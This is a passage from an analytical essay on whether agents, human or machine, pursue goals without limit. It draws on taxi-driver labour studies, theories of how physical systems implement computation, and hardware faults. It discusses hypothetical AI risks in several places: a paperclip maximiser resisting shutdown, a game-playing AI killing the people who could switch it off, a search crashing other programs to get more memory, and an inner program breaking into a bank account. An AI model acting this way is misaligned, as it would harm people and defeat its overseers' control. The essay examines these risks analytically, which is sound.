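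*Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014) repeated the analysis with electronic records of 8,802 drivers and more than five million shifts between 2009 and 2013. When Farber used each driver's own recorded wage and allowed for differences between drivers, the elasticity was −0.10. When he used the average earnings of a separate group of drivers on the same day, it was 0.59 (about 0.37 for day shifts and 0.62 for night shifts). Night drivers can more easily extend a good shift, because day drivers have to hand over the cab. Among new drivers, the elasticity grew from about 0.3 in the second week to about 0.7 in the third year, so experience seems to have made them better at taking advantage of good days.

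Farber also found that taxi drivers earned no more per hour in the rain, because slower traffic cancelled out the extra demand. This contradicts a popular explanation for the shortage of taxis in wet weather, that drivers earn more, reach their targets sooner and go home. About 7 per cent fewer cabs were on the road when it rained, which he thought was probably because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

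His results did not end the dispute. Using other drivers' earnings does not remove everything that affects both wages and hours on a particular day, as Farber had pointed out in earlier work. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, used New York's taxi records for 2013 to study what made a driver stop after a given trip. After eight and a half hours of work, a driver whose earnings for the day were 10 per cent higher was 3 per cent more likely to stop. He was 10 per cent more likely to stop if the extra money had come in the last hour, but extra money from the first four hours made little or no difference. They explain this by an earnings target that moves during the day. The target adjusts to about 40 per cent of a surprise in earnings within an hour and about 90 per cent within four hours, so a driver who has a good morning soon comes to expect the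 higher earnings.

Evidence from other places is also mixed. Dupas, Robinson and Saavedra (2020) found in *The Daily Grind* that Kenyan bicycle-taxi drivers became abruptly more likely to stop work once they had earned the cash they needed that day, but randomly assigned cash payments did not make them work less. *Taxi Drivers’ Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* treated cancelled bookings in Singapore as unexpected losses, and its results support the view that drivers work towards an income target.

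*Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers* (Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Stockholm with 109 people, most of them homeless, who sell a street paper on commission. A coin toss decided who received a 25 per cent bonus on each copy sold through a mobile payment system. A seller with a fixed monthly income target would have sold about 20 per cent fewer copies, but the sellers with the bonus sold an estimated 21 per cent more. This estimate is uncertain, because leaving out the largest seller halves it and makes it statistically insignificant. The bonus may also have raised sales by giving sellers more cash to buy their next batch of papers.

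The evidence counts against a rigid daily income target for most New York drivers, though recent earnings do seem to influence when they stop. Neither side of the debate has found anybody who maximises income without limit. In Farber's data the most common shift ended in its ninth or tenth hour, and only 7.7 per cent lasted twelve hours or more. The drivers he calls optimisers stop work too, because they are optimising a balance between money and time.

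### Moderation can itself be maximisation

An economist can argue that moderate behaviour is no evidence against maximisation. In Farber's version of the standard model, a driver chooses his hours to maximise his income minus the burden of effort, which rises more steeply the longer he works. He stops when the burden of another hour would outweigh the income from it.

A driver who stops work at an income target can still be maximising utility. Farber models him with a utility function that has a kink at the target income T. When the parameter that sets the size of the kink is 0.2, each dollar below the target is worth 1.2 units of utility and each dollar above it is worth 0.8. At some intermediate wages, another hour is worth working below the target but not above it, so the driver maximises his utility by stopping exactly at T, just as he would if he were following a strict target.

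A simpler example leaves out effort altogether. Suppose somebody has 100 units of a resource to divide between two uses, x and y, and wants to maximise

√x + √y, where x + y = 100

If 100 units are divided between two uses, x and y, and the quantity to maximise is √x + √y, an even split scores 14.14. A split of 60 and 40 scores 14.07, and giving everything to one use scores only 10. Each extra unit given to a use adds less than the one before, so moving units from the larger share to the smaller raises the score until the shares are equal. If the quantity to maximise is simply x, units given to y add nothing, and the best choice is 100 and 0. That choice looks fanatical and the even split does not, although both maximise perfectly.

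The square roots favour an even split but don't limit how much is worth having. With 10,000 units, the best split is 5,000 each and the score rises to 141.4. A machine with this utility function would divide its resources evenly between its two purposes, but it would still gain from every additional unit it could take from somebody else. The animal with a setpoint for blood sugar, by contrast, is worse off with more sugar beyond a certain point. Having several goals with diminishing returns explains why people divide their efforts, but not why they would ever stop acquiring.

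The economist's reply also has a weakness. Some utility function fits any behaviour, so calling a person a maximiser is informative only if we specify the function before looking at the behaviour. Farber's kinked function meets this requirement because it predicts an elasticity of −1 when wages are close to what drivers expect. On the half of days when average earnings came closest to their expected level, he found an elasticity of 0.38, so the function seems to have been largely wrong for these drivers.

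### Close to the optimum, and close to fanaticism

In some narrow tasks people come remarkably near to a mathematical optimum. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002), asked people to judge the height of a ridge that they could see, feel through a device that pushed back against their fingers, or both. If two measurements have independent errors, the most precise way to combine them is to weight each one by its reliability, which is the inverse of its variance:

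weight of vision = (1/σ²_vision) ÷ (1/σ²_vision + 1/σ²_touch)

If the typical error is 1 millimetre for sight and 2 for touch, sight should get a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2, and the combined error falls to about 0.9 millimetres. Ernst and Banks first measured how reliable each sense was alone. They then made the seen and felt heights differ slightly to measure how much each sense influenced the joint judgement. When they added visual noise, people relied more on touch, and both the weights and the precision came close to the formula's predictions.

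This experiment is good evidence against the view that human minds never optimise. It is not evidence that people pursue any goal without limit, since nobody in it sacrificed anything to learn the height of a ridge. It also does not show that the brain works through the formula, because long practice at seeing and touching things could have produced the same judgements.

Addiction is a more troubling case, because a person with a severe addiction may give up a job, savings and a family for a drug. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a drive can fail to switch off because the brain estimates what a food will do for the body partly from its taste. If the estimate is wrong, a person can keep eating after the body has had enough. They apply this to overeating, but a drug that acts directly on the brain might mislead it in a comparable way. Even so, many people with addictions use less when a clinic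 gives them vouchers for drug-free tests, so the drug still competes with other things they want. Addiction also tends to narrow attention to the next dose, whereas someone pursuing the drug without limit would try to secure a supply far into the future.

Zealots plan further ahead. Bobby Sands, an Irish republican prisoner, died in 1981 after 66 days on hunger strike, which shows that a political aim can override one of the body's strongest drives. But he and the other strikers had specific demands, and would have had a reason to eat if those were met. Someone devoted to converting the whole world comes closer to pursuing a goal without limit, because each new convert counts as progress. But that person still has to sleep, depends on followers with their own aims, and eventually dies.

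### From humans to machines

People show that general intelligence is possible without fanaticism, which refutes the claim that intelligence always produces a limitless maximiser. Other intelligences may still not resemble us. The world's eight billion people are not independent tests of whether intelligence leads to moderation, because they share an evolutionary history and have nearly identical bodies.

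That history gives the critics some further support. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, yet it produced people who want food, company and rest, and who use contraception. So selection for a single quantity need not produce a mind that pursues it. But if the result depends on how the selection worked, another process might produce a different kind of mind.

One thing that keeps people from pursuing a goal without limit is that they have many drives. Somebody absorbed in a project still gets hungry and lonely, and in Keramati and Gutkin's model, a strong unmet need reduces the reward from satisfying a different one. Machines don't automatically have competing needs, but their builders can add them. The simulated animals in that model are programs with setpoints. Experiments can test whether language models can keep several needs in balance.

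Fatigue is easier to leave out. The driver in Farber's model stops because each further hour tires him more than the last. For a machine, the tenth hour may take about as much electricity and cause about as much wear as the first. If each hour earns more than the electricity and wear cost, the calculation resembles the choice between 100 and 0, and the machine should work every hour it can unless it has some other reason to stop.

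Death limits how long people can pursue anything, and it makes very distant rewards less attractive to them. Operators can copy a program and restore it from a backup, so a machine could in principle have a much longer horizon. This would matter most for goals that are easier to achieve after years of acquiring resources. A machine that discounted the future steeply would gain little from the extra time.

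Other people restrain us too. Almost every large human project needs cooperation, and when someone takes too much, others refuse to help, compete with them, or send the police or an army. It is therefore hard to infer people's aims from their moderation, since a person with limitless aims but ordinary power may behave much like everyone else. A machine would face the same restraint as long as it needed other people or they could stop it. The restraint would weaken if the machine became far more powerful than everyone around it.

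## Does a computer do anything besides execute its code?

One argument against the paperclip scenario is that a machine cannot be fanatical about carrying out its program because it has physical limits, just as people get tired and die. A computer can overheat, break down, make mistakes or be unplugged.

When Kennaway wrote "The AI is its code", he was denying that a machine has a separate will. A critic can agree and add that the machine has no will to carry out the code either. The electrons in a processor follow the laws of physics whether or not the result matches what the programmer wrote. If the chip gets too hot, it slows down, and nothing in the program speeds it up. If a stray particle changes a stored number, the computer carries on with the wrong number. If somebody unplugs the computer while it is calculating the digits of pi, the calculation stops. Merely running a program does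 not give a computer a fanatic's tendency to make up for lost work, however ambitious the program.

People have made similar points in online discussions of AI risk. One participant in *Why are we sure that AI will want something* said that you can stop a chess computer just by turning off the program. In another discussion, someone said that chess and Go programs had become superhuman and found plans that people can't, yet nobody had seen one shut down other programs on the same computer to get more processing power for its game.

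The argument is right that a computer does not strive to run its code. But Kennaway's warning was about what a maximising program does while it runs. Such a program can do great damage before somebody stops it, even if the machine has no tendency to keep it running.

### How a machine runs a program

Programs are abstract. The same chess program can run on a laptop or a phone, and a person could carry it out with pencil and paper. The mathematical theory of computation studies these abstract objects, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that their relation to concrete things such as computers and brains needs separate investigation. Philosophers call this relation implementation. Roughly, a machine implements a program if we can map the machine's physical states to the program's states so that the physical changes match the program's steps.

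Suppose an electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each at either 4 or 7 volts, and the output is at 7 volts only when both inputs are. If 7 volts counts as 1 and 4 volts as 0, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we swap the labels, the same gate computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. So the physics doesn't determine which function the gate computes, but it does rule some out. No fixed labelling can turn this gate into one that gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, because that function gives 1 for two of the four input combinations and 0 for the other two, while this gate gives 7 volts for one combination and 4 volts for the other three.

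The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that suitable mappings are far too easy to find. He claimed that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, a simple abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains how the construction works for a rock. Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch the rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings constantly change the rock a little, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can therefore label all its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and all the others "B". Under this mapping the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for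 any other automaton of this kind.

Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim about the wall behind him. On the standard definition of computation, he said, the wall was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but his deeper objection was that nothing in the physics of an object makes one of its states a 0 or a 1, so somebody has to treat it as one. Searle contrasted computers with carburettors, which we define by a physical effect and so can't make out of just any material. Computers have no such restriction, and a cognitive scientist had suggested that even trained pigeons could peck as a Turing machine.

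If every wall runs every program, then every wall runs a utility maximiser, and Kennaway's warning would apply to walls as well.

Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do in those seven minutes. A system implements an automaton only if *every* state that maps to A would lead to a state that maps to B, even if the system's surroundings were slightly different. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that has no label. The system must also have physical states that would follow any rules this run never uses, such as one that leads from C to D. For example, a pocket calculator that is only ever used to add 2 and 3 must still be able to add 4 and 5 and get 9.

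Chalmers then found that this requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose an object contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that reliably passes through a sequence of states, and the dial is a part that stays in whichever of many positions it is set to. We can use one dial position for the actual run and other positions for the states that this run leaves out. The clock makes every transition reliable, so the object implements every automaton that takes no input.

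He therefore settled on automata whose states consist of many separate parts, each of which must correspond to its own part of the physical system. An automaton with 100 two-valued parts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combined states, or about 10³⁰, and each must lead to the right next state. A computer can meet this condition because engineers designed its parts to affect one another in the right way, but we have no reason to expect that a rock would meet it.

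Petroncini, in *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, thinks a more obvious difference is that engineers decide which voltages in a processor count as 1 before anyone runs a program, and that decision stays the same for every program. With the rock, somebody has to know the computation first and then label the rock to match. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes a related comparison with a list of whole numbers. We could pair the steps of any computation with 1, 2, 3 and so on, but this only numbers the steps. A chess engine can give us a good move that we did not know, but we would have to find the move ourselves before we could get it from the rock.

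In an argument about consciousness, Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) rejected Chalmers's appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. Bishop imagines engineers removing, one by one, the parts of a robot that handle inputs it never receives during a particular run. The robot behaves exactly as before, so it seems strange that removing unused parts should make any experience it has disappear.

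The responses a program would have given to other inputs matter for optimisation, whatever their relevance to consciousness. Suppose somebody records a chess engine's moves in a game it won and plays them back in a new game. The recording wins again if the opponent repeats their moves. If the opponent plays differently, the recording soon makes a bad or illegal move, while the engine would have looked for another way to win. Flint's test of whether a system returns to its target after a disturbance distinguishes the engine from the recording for the same reason.

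Philosophers still disagree about what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Kersten (2026), in a review of Neal G. Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, says it is harder than one might expect to justify the claim that a laptop is a computer and a bucket of water is not. *Mapping robustly mechanisms out* describes Anderson and Piccinini's "robust mapping account" as narrower than the view that everything computes.

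We can tell whether a machine steers its surroundings without first settling whether Searle is right that computation depends on an observer. Skalse defined an optimizer_2 by its effect on the world, as Searle defined a carburettor. A heating controller, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees whether or not anybody reads its voltages as 0s and 1s. So even if Searle is right, a machine could steer the world towards a terrible outcome without anyone agreeing on which program it was running.

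### When the result differs from the program

Even a machine that clearly implements a program does so imperfectly. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google reported finding a few faulty cores for every several thousand machines. A core is a part of a processor that carries out instructions. The faulty ones sometimes gave wrong answers without any warning. One made a consistent mistake when encrypting data and reversed it when decrypting, so a test that did both on that core found nothing wrong, but decrypting the data on other cores produced gibberish.

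*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar fault at Meta. One processor core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1 to the power of 52 right. The software used such calculations to find file sizes. When a size came out as 0, it treated the file as empty and did not write it, so data went missing. Meta's engineers tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with silent faults.

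Training a large AI model produces more of these effects because it keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 graphics processors, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. Training speed also varied by 1 to 2 per cent during the day because the processors slowed down in the midday heat.

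Language models can also give varying answers when the hardware is working properly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

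The differences came from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If we add 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtract 10²⁰, a typical computer gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If we subtract 10²⁰ from itself first and then add 0.1, it gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. One person's answer may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. When He and colleagues rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, although in a speed test their improved version took about 60 per cent longer than the ordinary software.

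This supports the physical argument less than the faulty cores do. The chips carried out the additions as their designers intended, but the software requested them in varying orders. The user saw an unexplained difference because the prompt was only one of the system's inputs. The faulty core at Meta, by contrast, gave an answer that correctly executing its instructions could not have produced.

### Errors do not make a machine cautious

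Errors, heat and wear affect how a computer runs its program, but they don't consistently make the machine less extreme. A hypothetical paperclip maximiser might score resisting its operators at 10 million and letting them switch it off at 1 million. In binary, the digit worth 16,777,216 is 0 in both scores. If a fault changed that digit to 1 in the score for complying, the score would rise to 17,777,216 and the machine would comply. Random errors could occasionally prevent a disaster in this way, but they could also occasionally cause one, because the same fault could make a machine resist after it had correctly decided to comply.

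Engineers also work hard to remove such errors, whatever the program does. Suppose a computer gets a particular calculation wrong once in a thousand attempts. If three computers do the calculation independently and the system takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong majority is about three in a million. Anyone who relied on hardware faults to moderate a maximiser would lose that protection as the hardware improved.

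Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, draws a more optimistic conclusion from the fact that software needs hardware. He compares the usual picture of AI with Descartes's view that an immaterial mind controls a physical body. Call the software f₁, the interpreter that runs it f₂ and the surrounding world f₃. What happens is then

f₃(f₂(f₁))

so a claim about how well f₁ performs by itself leaves out something essential. His main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and gives more weight to simpler ones. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest program, which depends on the reference machine that runs the program. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen reference machine can make AIXI behave very poorly. For instance, it may stick to one pointless routine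 because it gives great weight to the possibility that any departure would bring permanent disaster.

AIXI's reference machine, however, is a mathematical choice, not physical hardware. Bennett is right that a program's behaviour depends on what runs it, but the formula gives no reason to expect f₂ to weaken the pursuit of a goal. Most engineers choose an f₂ that carries out f₁ faithfully. Bennett also proposes upper bounds on intelligent behaviour, and suggests that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited, than theorised". But a system with a limit on how well it can learn could still pursue its goal as far as that limit allows.

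Cutting the power is a better restraint, since it stops a program whether or not the program is harmful, but it may come too late. The participant who said that you can stop a chess computer by turning it off called this only a "semi-adequate" solution, because a self-driving car that suddenly accelerates into a crowd may hit people before anyone can brake. With larger systems, more of the effects could continue after shutdown, including programs they have already started elsewhere.

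The effect of unplugging an intelligent machine also depends on what kind of thing the machine is. In *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, Olson (2019) favours the view that it would be a piece of hardware, an object of metal, plastic and silicon. On that view, running an intelligent program for an hour would make a desktop computer intelligent for an hour, and switching it off would make the thinker unintelligent again without destroying it. Many people would rather say that the thinker comes into existence with the program and could move to another computer by data transfer. Olson points out that a piece of hardware cannot move in this way. Someone switching off the computer doesn't have to settle that question, but does need to know whether a copy of the program is running on another machine.

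### When a side effect helps the program succeed

A side effect can become directed toward an outcome if something selects for it. Suppose a chess program stores every position it might reach. With about 35 legal moves in each position, looking five moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, gives roughly 53 million positions, and looking six ahead gives 1.8 billion. If each position takes 100 bytes, the first search needs about 5 gigabytes of memory and the second about 180. On a computer with 64 gigabytes, the second search will run out of memory unless the programmer has set a limit. The operating system may then kill one or more programs to free memory. Linux tends to choose a program that is using a lot of memory, so it will probably kill the search, but it sometimes kills another program instead.

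In an ordinary search, this is an accident, because the program compares only chess positions and takes no account of the other programs on the computer. But one participant in the discussion about superhuman chess programs described how a learning system could come to exploit the accident. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, uses a neural network to guide its search. In a variant where the network also controls how the search expands, a very broad search early in the game might use up the memory and cause the operating system to kill other programs. The search would then have more memory for the rest of the game and would judge positions better. Training would reinforce the broad early search because it led to better results, even though nothing in the system represented the other programs.

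Nobody in the discussion had seen this happen, and the participant who described it conceded that in some designs the benefit might look like random noise. Another replied that a programmer could prevent it with a simple limit on memory, and that someone proving theorems about goals would probably never think of it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes a cruder version that did happen, in a student project where programs evolved to play a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One program won by playing moves extremely far away. Its opponents tried to represent the enormous board, ran out of memory and crashed.

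Physical electronics offers more such opportunities. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one. He used a 10 by 10 square of logic cells on a chip that a computer can rewire, with no clock to keep the cells in step. The computer tested a population of 50 designs on the real chip, kept and altered the better ones, and repeated this for about 5,000 generations.

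The final circuit did the task well with fewer than 40 of its 100 cells. Thompson fixed the output of each cell in turn to see which ones mattered. Fixing several of them made the circuit work less well, even though the logic design gave them no connection through which they could affect its output. They must have influenced the other cells through some physical property of the chip. The circuit also did worse when he moved it to a different part of the same chip, and it worked reliably only within the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved.

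*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the circuits that scored well generated no signal of its own. It had become a radio receiver, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up a signal from computers in the same room.

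These experiments are the best evidence that a computer's program can leave out something important about what the machine does. They don't show that a physical object is more moderate than its program. In each case the selection process measured performance in the real world and kept whatever raised the score, including effects the experimenters had never considered.

### Can anyone seal off a solver?

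A commenter on *Two senses of “optimizer”* used the physical argument as a warning, with a SAT solver as the example. On paper, the solver's algorithm deals only with logical variables and conditions. Strictly speaking, though, the thing that runs is an arrangement of matter that corresponds to the algorithm under some mapping, not the algorithm itself, and this matter inevitably affects the matter around it. The commenter concluded that every optimizer_1 is an optimizer_2 that somebody has managed to confine, and that keeping it confined is an engineering problem in which there is always some leak.

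Skalse agreed that a program which looks safe as an algorithm could be dangerous because of what the hardware does, but he did not accept that this removed his distinction. He argued that software that solves linear programs differs from software that optimises the state of the computer it is installed on, and that people should examine how leaky the boundary is in each case.

Another participant argued that any solver inevitably has some effect on its surroundings, but an optimizer_2 must systematically bring about a particular state of them. A further commenter imagined a computer wired so that starting the solver blew a fuse. The solver would then change its surroundings every time, but without selecting the blown fuse over other outcomes.

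A computer can have a large physical effect that its program does not steer. Suppose a solver checks all 2⁵⁰ combinations of 50 true-or-false variables at a rate of a billion per second, which takes about 13 days. A computer that uses 500 watts will release about 156 kilowatt-hours of heat in that time, enough to warm a small room noticeably. If somebody opens a window, the solver does nothing to compensate, whereas a thermostat, which uses far less power, would turn on the heating to keep the temperature steady. The solver also never selects a combination because checking it gives off more heat.

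The distinction holds for a plain solver, but a search is harder to isolate when the candidates are themselves programs. The solver may have to run them to evaluate them, and one of them could be an optimizer_2. A commenter gave the example of an AI searching for the program that answers a question fastest. The winning program might use the computer's circuits to emit radio waves, reach a nearby wireless router, break into a bank account and order better hardware to get the answer sooner, even if nobody had asked it to act on the answer.

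Skalse replied that an optimisation algorithm inside a very intelligent system need not be very intelligent or have access to the rest of the system's information. The commenter thought that the inner program might build a model of the world by using its hardware as a sensor. The bank robbery is pure speculation, but Bird and Layzell's circuit did use radio waves, without any model of the world.

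As a remedy, the same commenter suggested scoring each program with a fixed formula that estimates its speed, instead of timing it. Buying faster hardware shortens the measured time but leaves the estimate unchanged, so a program that does this gains no advantage in the search. Similarly, if Thompson had scored his circuits in a simulator that modelled only their logic, the evolved circuits could not have relied on the chip's physical properties.

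The commenter who believed that every solver leaks objected to this kind of remedy because all feedback comes from the real world, the only place where a computation can happen. That is true, and a fault could corrupt a stored estimate as easily as any other number. But a search can exploit such a fault only if some of the candidates it tries can cause the fault and score better as a result. A paperclip maximiser would not need such a leak, since its makers would have deliberately connected it to factories and bank accounts.

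## What does a program need, beyond running, to pursue a goal without limit?

Connecting a program to factories and bank accounts gives it power, but doesn't make it a maximiser. A payroll program may move millions of pounds every month for twenty years without looking for a way to move more. Kennaway argued that a utility maximiser can be dangerous without zeal, because its code is enough. A critic can accept this and still say that the code would have to provide several abilities that most programs lack.

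To pursue a goal by every available means, a program needs a goal about the world outside the computer, not just about values inside the computation. It needs a model of the world that includes the machine it runs on, and it has to search over its own possible actions in that model. It must never reach a point where it has done enough. The goal must also persist, because a program that lost its goal after each action could not carry out a plan that takes years.

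A program can do a lot of damage even if it doesn't pursue a goal without limit. The Morris worm of 1988 copied itself onto thousands of computers, often several times onto the same one, and had no model of the world. But it did not use every available means to spread, because it had only the few break-in methods its author had written into it and could not find new ones when administrators closed those holes.

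### A goal about the world

A sorting routine compares numbers in the computer's memory and rearranges them until each is no larger than the next. If the numbers are house prices and somebody changes them all to zero, the list is already in order and the routine has nothing to rearrange. Nothing in the routine refers to houses, so any ordered list meets its stopping condition, even if the prices are wrong.

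If a machine's utility function reads a paperclip counter in its memory, the machine can get the highest score by writing the largest possible number there, without making any paperclips. A paperclip maximiser has to judge its actions by how many paperclips it expects there to be in the world, and treat the counter only as evidence of that number.

In an online discussion of AI risk, one participant argued that agents are a tiny subset of all programs, and that agents with goals about the real world are a tiny subset of those. The participant said that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo could become far stronger and its utility function still wouldn't cover atoms. Even within a game, a goal may cover less than it seems to. Someone who plays chess against AlphaZero while secretly trying only to have more pawns after ten moves might succeed, even though AlphaZero uses pawns too.

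The same participant added that a system is an agent only relative to an environment. A person in outer space without a suit soon stops being much of an agent, and AlphaGo would stop being formidable if somebody connected its inputs and outputs to a chess board. Skalse's linear program solver, wired to a robot's motors, is similar.

Another participant replied that a system might not care about atoms for several reasons. It might be unable to represent physical things, it might represent them but never have learned that its game runs on a computer in a larger world, or it might know this and still value only the game. This participant argued that the third kind of system would be dangerous, because controlling the physical world is a useful way to control the game. For instance, it could kill everyone who might switch the game off. The first participant answered that whether a computer keeps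 running the game is a fact about our world, and a goal about Go as an abstract game gives no reason to care about it.

They could both be right, because they may have had different goals in mind. "Find the best move in this position" is a mathematical question whose answer stays the same if somebody unplugs the computer, while "Bring it about that this game ends in a win" is a goal that unplugging it would defeat. In ordinary play the two goals lead to the same moves, so nobody could tell from a record of the games which one a system had.

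### A model that includes the machine

A conventional chess engine represents the pieces on the 64 squares, whose turn it is and a few details such as whether a player may still castle. It does not represent the plug of the computer it runs on, however hard it searches for a win. A thousand times more computing power would only let it look further ahead in the same game.

Most engines receive one fact about their surroundings, the time left on the clock, and use it to decide how long to search. The boundary is therefore not entirely clean. But the engine has no action that could add an hour to the clock, and it cannot predict what such an action would do.

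A more capable learning system might work out for itself that it runs on a computer. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Michael K. Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind, gives a reason to doubt this for imitation learners, which are programs that predict what a human would do and then do it. Cohen and Hutter are answering an argument, which they trace to Yudkowsky, that very good prediction requires choices about where to direct attention, so some part of the predictor will make these choices with accurate prediction as its goal. According to this argument, that part will try to take control of humanity and all its resources, because doing so would help with most goals.

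Cohen and Hutter reply by comparing two models this part might have of the effects of its choices. In Model N, its choices affect only the calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In Model M, they change the state of a particular computer on Earth, and through it the surroundings. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect outside until it delivers its result. But Model N is much simpler, and a good learner prefers simpler explanations that fit the evidence, so it would adopt Model N and have no reason to look for a way out.

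Model M needs an additional rule that the physics of the Earth does not supply. For each action under consideration, the rule specifies how to alter the state of one particular machine in the model. Model M might seem to need nothing extra, because a system that predicts people must already contain a description of the Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a description covers only what this computer actually does. To choose between actions, a system must also predict what would happen if it did something that it will not in fact do.

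This argument is strong for a pure predictor, but it covers only leaks that a system would have to find by reasoning. Bird and Layzell's circuit picked up radio waves without needing any model of them, because selection kept whatever scored well.

Cohen and Hutter's argument applies much less well to today's language-model agents, because it depends on an agent's outputs having no visible effects before its task is finished. Developers train these agents with tools. The agent writes a command, which changes a file or fetches a web page, and the result comes back as further input. Model N cannot explain why a file is different after the agent edits it. The training text also contains a great deal about language models, the companies that make them and the data centres that run them, and developers often tell a model which model it is. For such a system, "my outputs act on a computer" may well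 be the simplest explanation of the evidence.

This does not refute Cohen and Hutter, because they defend only imitation learners and accept that other kinds of AI may be dangerous. Part of their point may still hold, since an agent that had worked only on sealed test machines could explain all its experience with a model in which its commands change one file system and there is no planet around it. But if the agent had also read about where such machines are and who operates them, it could much more easily arrive at a model that includes the outside world.

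### A search over actions

Search means generating possible actions, predicting their results and choosing by comparing them. How dangerous a search is depends heavily on which actions it can generate. In another online exchange, somebody imagined asking an AI for the plan most likely to beat a chess grandmaster, without restricting it to moves on the board. The AI might suggest asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. He would realise that his opponent knew about an affair, and would lose on purpose. Stockfish, a chess engine, will never find this plan, however deeply it searches, because it considers only legal moves.

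Some systems get good results without this kind of search. In familiar situations, Skalse's table-based agent may do as well as a system that plans. The two are likely to differ in new situations, where a planner can work out an action nobody has tried before.

### A limited goal without a stopping point

It seems easy to make a maximiser safe by giving it a modest goal. Suppose we ask for 100 paperclips, and the utility function gives 1 if the machine has made at least 100 and 0 otherwise. Then

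EU(action) = P(at least 100 paperclips | action)

No outcome scores more than 1, so a billion paperclips are worth no more than a hundred. But the machine can't be certain it has finished, because it may have miscounted or one of the clips may be defective.

Suppose it is 99.9% sure after its first count. Checking again lets it find and replace a missing clip, and if each check removes nine tenths of the remaining risk, the probability rises to 99.99%, then to 99.999%. After n checks it is

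P = 1 − 0.001 × 0.1ⁿ

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a machine that has to make a million paperclips. He points out that a sensible reasoner never gives zero probability to having failed, so the machine can always raise its estimated probability of success by checking again. Each check raises it by less than the last, but never by zero. If the utility function counts only success, checking therefore always scores higher than stopping. Making spare clips, buying better cameras and preventing a shutdown could also raise the probability.

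The physical computer might provide a stopping point by accident. If it stores the probability of success as an ordinary 64-bit number, the value would round to exactly 1 after fourteen checks, and further checks would bring no measurable gain. This protection is fragile, because a programmer could instead store the probability of failure, which is a common way to avoid rounding errors. The machine could then keep distinguishing smaller and smaller chances of failure, down to numbers with hundreds of zeros after the decimal point.

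A deliberate stopping point is easy to specify. If each check subtracts 0.0005 units of utility, the first is worth making because it adds 0.0009, but the second is not because it adds only 0.00009. Simon's aspiration level would also work, since a machine that accepts any result above 99% would stop after its first count. The limit comes from the utility subtracted for each check in the first case and from the rule for stopping in the second, not from the number of paperclips in the goal.

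### A goal that persists

The payroll program keeps the same task for twenty years because nobody changes its code. A chess engine's objective persists for the same reason, but the engine does not need to keep its plans from one move to the next. An operator could replace it with a fresh copy after every move, giving the copy only the current position, and the copy would still play competently.

A tool-using language model receives its task as text. The software around it feeds that text back at each step, along with the results of earlier commands. If the text grows too long, the software may shorten it, and part of the original request may disappear. Once the session ends, the request is lost unless the agent or the software has saved it, for example in a file of notes for the next session.

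A program pursuing a goal without limit would also resist changes to that goal, and to do so it would need a model that includes itself. A program with no representation of its own code can keep the same objective for decades, but it cannot act to stop anyone from changing that objective.

The table applies the five requirements to a sorting routine, a chess engine and a language-model agent asked to repair a program.

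| Requirement | Sorting routine | Chess engine | Language-model agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
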